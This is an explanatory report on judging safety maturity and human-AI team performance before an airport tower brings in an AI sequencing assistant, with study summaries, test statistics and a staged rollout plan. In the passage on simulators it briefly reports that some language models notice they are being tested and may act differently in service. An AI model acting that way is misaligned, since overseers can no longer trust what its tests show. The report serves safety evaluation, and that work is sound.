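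The three elements a group chooses needn't be its weakest. At a North American chemical site in 2018, human factors in design was one of the two weakest elements, but the group chose organisational change, staffing and workload, and performance under pressure. Edmonds defends this freedom because design matters less to a company that neither designs nor buys much equipment. That reason would not apply to an airport about to install an AI assistant.

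A typical group consists of safety managers, engineering managers, operational managers and any human factors coordinators. It doesn't include the controllers who would use the assistant, so the result mainly shows what managers believe about the controllers' work.

### Do better grades mean fewer accidents?

None of the four tools comes with data showing that organisations with higher grades have fewer accidents.

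| Tool | Who assesses | Basis of the grade | Link to accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-part test | Regulators or the organisation | Documents, records and interviews | "Effective" requires evidence of a safety benefit, process by process |
| SMART | Managers and safety staff, with outside analysts in the fuller version | Opinions with explanations | None; the article reports no results from use |
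| RM3 | ORR's inspectors or the company | Interviews, documents and site visits | Accident inquiries informed the criteria |
| Human Factors Maturity Model | A group of managers, led by a consultant | Cards chosen by agreement | Past accidents support the choice of elements |

RM3 draws on inquiries into disasters such as the explosion at the Texas City refinery, and Edmonds matches eight major accidents with human factors topics. This is good evidence that the topics matter, but it doesn't show that a company is safer at level 4 than at level 2, because the inquiries leave out companies that had the same weaknesses but no accident. Edmonds also works for the consultancy that owns the model.

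ORR is in a good position to test the link because it grades management with RM3 and measures harm separately, through an index of deaths and weighted injuries and through models of risk. Researchers could compare each company's grades with the harm it causes over the following years, allowing for size and type of traffic. The grades would have to come first, because an inspector who knows about a recent accident may well mark the company down, which would make the grades look better at predicting accidents than they are.

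### How AI assistants could affect safety culture

The assistant could also make a tower's reporting worse. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), part of the HAIKU project's work, examines this possibility using a EUROCONTROL questionnaire on safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine how seriously people take safety. The questionnaire has 48 items in eight areas, and more than 30 European countries have applied it to air traffic services.

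Normally, many staff fill in the questionnaire anonymously. But aviation had no AI assistants that could take the initiative (EASA's category 2B and above), so three experts instead judged how such assistants might change the answers. The most experienced, who had worked on more than 30 safety culture surveys, assessed all 48 items first. The other two reviewed the assessment separately, raising questions and suggesting alternatives. All three then met to settle the result.

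| Expected impact | Areas of safety culture |
|---|---|
| High | Colleagues' commitment to safety; just culture and reporting; risk handling |
| Medium | Staff and equipment; procedures and training; communication and learning; collaboration and involvement |
| Low | Management's commitment to safety |

"Just culture" means that an organisation doesn't punish honest mistakes but doesn't tolerate gross negligence. A high impact can be good or bad, and the experts found roughly as many possible benefits as harms, though they thought the harms could be more dramatic. People might come to see safety as the AI's job, and they might report less for fear of blame. But an assistant could also record events as they happen and leave the person to add an explanation.

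Automatic recording would help with the 42 wrong sequences that nobody in the tower reported. It could also make matters worse if managers used the recordings to police individual controllers, as the study warns. Early work with controllers gave no sign that the tower assistant, at category 2A, would harm safety culture. But a veto key is enough to cause fear of blame, even when the AI has little autonomy.

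The study is useful as a list of things to watch, and describes its results as speculative. The sample was only three people, and two of them started from the first one's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate assessments would be. All three worked on research into human-AI teaming in aviation and know the subject well, but they were predicting how pilots and controllers would feel about systems that nobody had used.

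The plan was to give the questionnaire to about 50 pilots and controllers after they had used HAIKU's prototypes in simulations. Their answers would be better evidence on workload and trust than on blame, because a simulated accident carries no risk of prosecution. A tower can add to this evidence by surveying its controllers before it introduces the assistant and again a year later.

### Learning to score well

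Once a grade affects a company's licence, contracts or reputation, its managers have a reason to improve the grade with as little effort as possible. A safety manager who has read the description of level D can write documents to match it and change nothing in the tower. SM ICG recommends against scoring an SMS and warns that scores may encourage the wrong behaviour. A regulator that wants scores anyway should give much more credit for effective processes than for documents, and shouldn't use the total as a pass mark.

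Suppliers face a similar temptation. The safety culture study points out that if more autonomous systems take more work to certify, developers will tend to describe their products as less autonomous. The tower's supplier might say the assistant is only an adviser because the controller can veto its changes, without mentioning what happens when the controller does nothing.

Abolishing grades would remove the temptation, but it would also make weak processes harder to find and compare. Using assessors from outside the organisation is a better answer, since they have less to gain from a good result, but they still need skill. Accou and Reniers cite one researcher's conclusion that most regulators can't assess how effective a company's SMS is, and suggest that this reflects a lack of audit tools that measure effectiveness consistently. SM ICG wants inspectors to work in teams and train on real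 cases. The ORR says on the web page for its *Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3)* that it aims for its own staff to use the model more fairly and consistently, which suggests that inspectors have not always read the levels in the same way.

Who picks the evidence matters as much as who judges it. Suppose that a tower has marked many hazards as closed, but 30% of them are not really fixed. If an assessor picks ten closed hazards at random and checks each one in the tower, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

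1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 97%

If the safety manager picks the ten, the chance could be zero. An outside assessor who accepts a prepared folder therefore adds little.

Interviews with front-line staff are harder to prepare for, if the assessor chooses the interviewees and managers stay out of the room. Questions about particular events work best, because anyone can learn to say that the tower has an open reporting culture, but it is much harder to rehearse an answer to "What was the last wrong sequence you saw, and what happened after you reported it?" In the example, several controllers might reply that they stopped reporting because nothing ever changed. The assessor could not learn this from the perfect record of replies.

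Managers are worth interviewing too. Stroeve and colleagues summarise interviews with 48 middle managers in European aviation, who typically relied more on their own judgement and that of key staff than on formal safety indicators. Even an accurate, up-to-date indicator can have no influence on decisions. An assessor can check whether indicators are used by asking a manager to name one that recently changed a plan.

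Operational records are the strongest check because the assistant's log and the radar recordings exist even when nobody fills in a form. There were 60 wrong sequences in the records, compared with 18 in the reports. But no single source is enough, and ORR based its annual report for 2025 to 2026 on inspections and investigations as well as RM3 assessments. The records can't be used to find out why a controller kept quiet, and checking them can damage the trust that reporting depends on. The engineer should therefore remove names before passing on the results.

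Even with records, the result depends on how a wrong sequence is defined. If the tower counted only sequences that left less than the required spacing, the total might fall from 60 to two, and the share reported could look excellent. The definition should be in writing before the assistant goes live, and an outside assessor should apply it to a few randomly chosen hours of raw recordings.

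## From checklist answers to measured team performance

A checklist records what a project has prepared and what its members believe about it. An operator also needs measurements of what the people and the AI achieve together, especially when the AI is wrong or stops working, before calling a human-AI team more than early-stage. Projects often lack these measurements. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testers have focused on the technical system's performance and neglected how its human operators work with it.

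These measurements should start before the product is finished. DoD's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for testing calibrated trust and human-machine teaming during development to avoid costly rework.

### Six things to measure

| What to measure | How, in the tower | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Joint results | Delays, go-arounds and spacing | Whether the person, the AI or light traffic produced the result |
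| Detection of AI errors | The share of planted bad changes that controllers stop | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
| Recovery | Unannounced shutdowns in heavy traffic, timed until the controller has a safe order again | Skills that fade after months of use |
| Workload | Ratings during or after the task; heart rate | Ratings depend on memory and candour; a fast heart may mean stress, interest or surprise |
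| Situation awareness | Pauses in a simulation, with questions about the traffic | Awareness between the pauses |
| Reliance that matches reliability | Changes accepted and rejected, split into good and bad ones | Why the controller accepted a change |

A human-AI team's result means little without a comparison. If delays fall in the month after an AI assistant is installed, the weather may have improved. Controllers should therefore work through equally difficult simulated traffic with and without the assistant, half of them starting with it and half without.

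Recovery needs its own test because designers tend to assume it will happen. Aircraft safety analyses describe how the crew will respond to each failure, but Neogi and colleagues point out that crews don't always respond as designers expect. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked committees at SAE, a standards body, to address these human considerations. The industry still has no well-established document on how to validate assumptions about how crews will respond.

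Reliance is the easiest of the six to measure badly, because the obvious measure, how often a person accepts the AI's advice, may be high only because nobody is checking. Suppose 2% of the AI's proposed changes are bad, and accepting a bad change does 50 times as much harm as vetoing a good one. The three controllers below are illustrative.

| Controller | Bad changes stopped | Good changes stopped | Correct decisions | Harm per 1,000 changes |
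|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 98% | 1,000 |
| Balanced | 95% | 5% | 95% | 99 |
| Very cautious | 99% | 16% | 84% | 167 |

The controller who never checks makes the most correct decisions and does by far the most harm. The tower therefore needs both veto rates. From these it can also calculate a standard measure of how well a controller tells good changes from bad ones:

d′ = *z*(share of bad changes stopped) − *z*(share of good changes stopped)

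Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The balanced controller and the very cautious one both have a d′ of about 3.3, so they are equally good at spotting errors. The cautious one needs less doubt to reject a change, and discussing when to veto might be enough to help. If d′ were low, controllers would need better information on the screen or more training.

### How SafeTeam chooses measures

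SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025) offers about thirty measures and a method for choosing among them, because using every available measure would exhaust a project's controllers. The evaluator first describes the users, the setting, how people and the system interact, and what the system is meant to improve or might make worse. The evaluator then uses the risks to decide whether to assess the quality of the cooperation, people's attitude to the AI, or the operator's state, such as vigilance. Finally, the evaluator picks measures that suit the available time, equipment and expertise.

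A good measure changes when the thing of interest changes, doesn't change when other things do, and helps to identify the cause. As a measure of trust, the number of vetoes meets only the first of these criteria. It falls as trust rises, but it may also fall because controllers are busy, and a rise doesn't show whether the assistant has got worse or the controllers have become more nervous. SafeTeam addresses this by combining different kinds of evidence. If vetoes fall while controllers report a heavy workload and look at the strips less often, the cause is probably not growing trust.

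Measuring a team can also change how it performs. People may try harder when they know somebody is watching, and frequent questions interrupt the work. SafeTeam therefore gives weight to how intrusive a measure is and whether operators accept it.

The method is for people without a human factors background, but some of the most useful measures still need a specialist. SafeTeam rates pausing a simulation to question the operator as expert work, because someone has to choose relevant questions and know the right answers at that moment. A novice can administer simple trust questionnaires. A project team that chose measures for convenience would therefore collect a lot of self-reports from controllers but too little evidence of what they had noticed.

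SafeTeam acknowledges that researchers tested many of the measures in laboratories, where they could control other influences. In real work, those influences are harder to separate. For example, pupil size and answers to one of the trust questionnaires change with workload as well as trust. The project's own systems were mostly advisory tools at about EASA's Level 1, so the project has little experience of measuring teamwork with more autonomous AI.

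### A Dutch framework and the real sequence assistant

*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) combines measurements of this kind with legal and organisational questions. Its framework covers ten areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and both societal and environmental sustainability. Stroeve and Everdij work at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), and Kirwan wrote the HAIKU question set.

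Assessors follow a seven-step cycle. They set objectives and criteria, describe the whole system including its people, list conditions that may vary, and build critical scenarios from them. They then assess each area, evaluate the results together, and improve their methods or data where the results are too uncertain. Each area is rated acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. If the evidence can't distinguish between two ratings, the area gets both, so a manager can see the uncertainty. The design is sent back if any area is unacceptable.

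The worked example is HAIKU's sequence assistant, a prototype for Alicante Airport in Spain. A machine-learning model predicts when each arrival will land, and a conventional optimisation program works out the order. When the order changes, the flight strips blink for ten seconds, and if the controller does nothing, the new order stays on the screen. To reject it, the controller clears a different aircraft. No aircraft moves without the controller's clearance, so a missed change causes harm indirectly. In one scenario, a distracted controller misses the change, hesitates, and then clears a departure because its strip is now first. By then the next arrival is too close and has to go around.

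In spring 2025, eight controllers with 3 to 17 years of experience tried the assistant in a full tower simulator, with up to 40 landings and take-offs an hour. They liked its early warnings of conflicts and found its explanations clear, though some wanted the explanations sooner. They found it rather conservative, and Stroeve and colleagues rated its effect on efficiency as neutral. The researchers judged that it had not yet reached level 6 for either technology readiness or human readiness.

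Nobody had tested whether controllers detect the assistant's errors, although an earlier hazard workshop had recommended doing so by planting false alarms in a simulation. The controllers left that workshop confident that they could compensate for the assistant's failures. They may be right, but a measurement should replace their opinion as evidence.

The difference in effort helps to explain the gap. The one-day checklist review took six people, while the simulation took eight people and about 90 days, including preparation and analysis. Planting a few errors in the simulation would have added little work, so a project that runs one should include them from the start.

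The final ratings still spanned a wide range, with safety, resilience, human factors and accountability rated acceptable or tolerable, while responsibility and liability might be unacceptable. The findings on accountability and responsibility came mainly from an interview with one company director. Stroeve and colleagues didn't assess the assistant quantitatively or compare their framework with any other, so the example shows that people can carry out the process but not that it leads to safer designs. They propose deliberately introducing errors in further simulations, testing the landing predictions on real traffic, and simulating many runway operations to estimate how often two aircraft would conflict.

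### What drone pilots did and what they reported

NASA researchers Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested an assistant for drone pilots in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*. Ten certified pilots each supervised four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire. Each pilot flew four trials of about 15 minutes, two with the assistant and two without, and half the pilots started with it. In one scenario, a single drone's battery drained abnormally fast, and in the other, worsening visibility affected all four drones.

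The assistant displayed a mission risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a message whenever the score changed. At scores of 50 or higher, it also recommended an action, such as sending a drone back to base. Pilots without the assistant could take the same actions but had to notice the problem themselves.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the battery fault | 2 of 10 pilots | 10 of 10 |
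| Acted on the poor visibility | 5 of 10 pilots | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to act on the visibility | 67 seconds (5 pilots) | 34 seconds (10 pilots) |
| Workload rating | 22.37 | 20.93 |
| Situation awareness rating (maximum 46) | 27.40 | 27.25 |
| Trust rating (maximum 5) | 4.33 | 4.55 |

The differences in workload, awareness and trust were not statistically significant. Most pilots failed to notice the battery fault without the assistant, yet pilots rated their awareness about the same with or without it. Those who hadn't noticed the fault couldn't report that they had missed it. Pausing the simulation to ask about each drone's battery would have tested awareness better.

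Dulchinos and colleagues say the study found no significant differences in objective performance either, but this understates the difference shown by the counts in the table. In the battery scenario, eight pilots acted only with the assistant and none acted only without it. If the assistant made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time (2 × 0.5<sup>8</sup>). For the poor visibility scenario, the probability is about 6%. The response times are harder to compare because the averages leave out pilots who never acted.

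The study was exploratory, and its design favored the assistant. The researchers scripted alerts and recommendations that pointed to real problems and suitable actions, so the pilots never had to reject bad advice or cope with a missing alert. Nine of the ten followed the recommendations in both scenarios, but this can't show whether the pilots matched their reliance to the assistant's reliability, because the assistant was always reliable. Workload was low even in the harder scenario, so the assistant had little to reduce.

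### Watching risk during the operation

A risk score that changes during a flight is an example of in-time safety management, which is meant to detect a growing risk soon enough for people to act on it. *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System*, by Prinzel, Krois and colleagues, describes this approach as an evolution of the ordinary SMS. Such a system would combine data from many sources during operation, use machine learning to look for early signs of trouble, and help people decide what to do. It would also learn from operations that went well.

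Accidents are too rare to provide such warnings. Prinzel and colleagues cite figures for scheduled US airlines that amount to seven major accidents in about 210 million flight hours between 2010 and 2021. Near misses are more common, with at least 46 reported in July 2023 alone, but data from everyday operations accumulate even faster.

After every landing, the tower can see how far off the assistant's prediction was. Suppose 5% of predictions are normally wrong by more than 30 seconds, and the airport handles 300 landings a day (illustrative figures). A monitor checks each successive group of 20 landings and pauses the assistant if five or more predictions were that far off. Chance alone would trigger a pause in about 0.26% of groups, or roughly once a month, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. The monitor could detect a real problem, such as an unusual wind, within about two hours,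 much sooner than a monthly review of a safety performance indicator would.

Monitoring the controller is harder, because a log of accepted changes doesn't show whether anyone looked at them. Monitoring can also create work. Prinzel and colleagues warn that in-time systems may place new burdens on people, and a controller who has to watch the traffic, the assistant and the assistant's monitor may well be worse off. The tower's monitor should therefore pause the assistant automatically and tell the controller plainly that it has done so.

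### How many clean trials are enough?

The 3/*n* rule for checked decisions also applies to test trials. It assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance *p* of failure. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

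To support a failure rate below one in 1,000, a project needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials in total if one fails. Even an assistant with a true failure rate of one in 3,000, three times better than required, has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

Testing the AI and the person separately can reduce the number of trials needed. If the assistant proposes a bad change less than once in 1,000 times and controllers miss fewer than 5% of bad changes, a wrong order should take effect less than once in 20,000 changes. Showing that directly would take 60,000 trials in which no wrong order took effect. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if controllers are no worse at catching errors when the assistant is more likely to make them, and heavy traffic may affect both. If most bad changes occur when controllers miss half of them, the rate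 is closer to one in 2,000.

Simulator trials are seldom independent, because the same few people do many of them. Suppose twelve controllers complete 250 trials each, 3,000 in all, with no failures. If one controller in ten has a habit that leads to missed changes, such as looking down to write notes, there is a 28% chance (0.9<sup>12</sup>) that none of the twelve has it. More trials with the same twelve people would not lower that chance. Repeating the same traffic scenario has a similar weakness, since controllers learn what is coming.

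Simulators also make errors too easy to catch. A controller who sees ten bad changes in an hour will start looking for them, but may not if they appear only every few weeks. The Alicante prototype's landing predictions come from a model trained on about 1,000 hours of simulator traffic, so a simulator test examines it on much the same kind of traffic. Real pilots and winds may differ. The think tank CNAS (2024) sensibly recommends that test plans state how much they will use simulation and how they will validate it, and that testing include real-world conditions. Some current language models pick up signs that they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test could be a poor guide to their behaviour in service.

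Updating the AI makes earlier test results less reliable, as it does a human readiness rating. DoD warns that the performance of opaque AI components is unknown in untested scenarios. After an update, even familiar traffic may be an untested scenario. Stroeve and colleagues exclude AI that keeps learning in service from their framework, partly because it has no stable configuration to assess.

Some evidence from an old version can still apply to a new one. Suppose the tower has shown a failure rate below 0.1% for one version, then runs recorded traffic through the next version and finds that 1% of its changes differ. In the worst case, all of those fail, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.1%. If the team then tests 30 randomly chosen differing changes and finds no failures, the failure rate among all the differing changes is probably below 10%, which lowers the overall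 limit to about 0.2%. This saves a lot of testing, but it depends on controllers reacting to the unchanged cases as they did before.

### From checklist review to routine use

Moving from simulation to live work in stages has a precedent. NLR's *The influence of automation support on performance, workload and situation awareness* describes SARA, an advisory tool for air traffic controllers. Researchers examined performance, workload and situation awareness with the tool in a simulation and then in an operational trial.

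The tower could follow the same route. In limited use, the assistant would work only in quiet hours, in conditions the developers have trained it for, and with controllers who have taken the tests. A colleague would watch, and each change would need a key press. Routine use would extend to busy hours. The thresholds below are illustrative, and the regulator would need to agree to them.

| Evidence | Before limited use | Before routine use |
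|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy | No seriously wrong order in 3,000 changes, while the assistant runs beside live traffic and controllers can't see it | The same in another 3,000 changes, with controllers using it |
| Detection of its errors | At most 2 misses in 124 planted errors during radio calls, and the same at other times | The same result after six months of use, in heavier simulated traffic |
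| Recovery | Every controller keeps aircraft safely apart after an unannounced shutdown | The same, with no slower recovery than before |
| Workload and awareness | No worse in the simulator than without the assistant | No worse on ordinary shifts |
| Reliance | Controllers stop no more than 5% of good changes | Vetoes also rise in conditions where the assistant is less accurate |
| Joint results | No loss of spacing and no extra go-arounds in the simulator | The same on live traffic, with some gain in delays or safety |

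Two misses in 124 planted errors is about the weakest result that supports a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. If the tower has 20 controllers and all of them take part, each would face six or seven planted errors in each condition. Testing everyone also ensures that no controller with a dangerous habit goes untested. Planted errors have to be used only in the simulator, even after the assistant goes live, because nobody should show a false order to a controller who is handling real aircraft.

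The 3,000 changes would take 50 days if the assistant proposed 60 a day across all traffic. If it ran only in quiet hours, it might propose just ten a day, and this limited use would last about ten months. To finish sooner, an airport could extend the hours in steps, first running the assistant in each new period without showing controllers its proposals. An independent reviewer also has to judge each order afterwards, which may be the largest cost.

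The key press should stay throughout limited use because it makes it possible to tell accepted changes from unnoticed ones in the log. An unanswered change shows that somebody was too busy or didn't see it. If the airport later wants to restore the silence rule to save effort, it should repeat the detection tests under that rule, since the earlier results came from a different division of work.

If a seriously wrong order takes effect, the assistant should go straight back to running unseen until someone has found the cause. HAIF similarly makes demotion faster than promotion. A new version should also run unseen until the team has replayed recorded traffic and tested the changes that differ. Controllers on shift need the authority to switch the assistant off at any time without proving that it was wrong.

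These requirements could keep a useful assistant out of service for a year or more. Controllers also make sequencing errors without it, so the airport should measure those too. If controllers working alone produce a seriously wrong order once in 500 changes, requiring the assistant to reach one in 1,000 may delay an improvement, and a less strict limit would be reasonable for limited use. The tests of detection and recovery should stay as they are, because an assistant that is better on average can still fail in ways that controllers have never had to handle.
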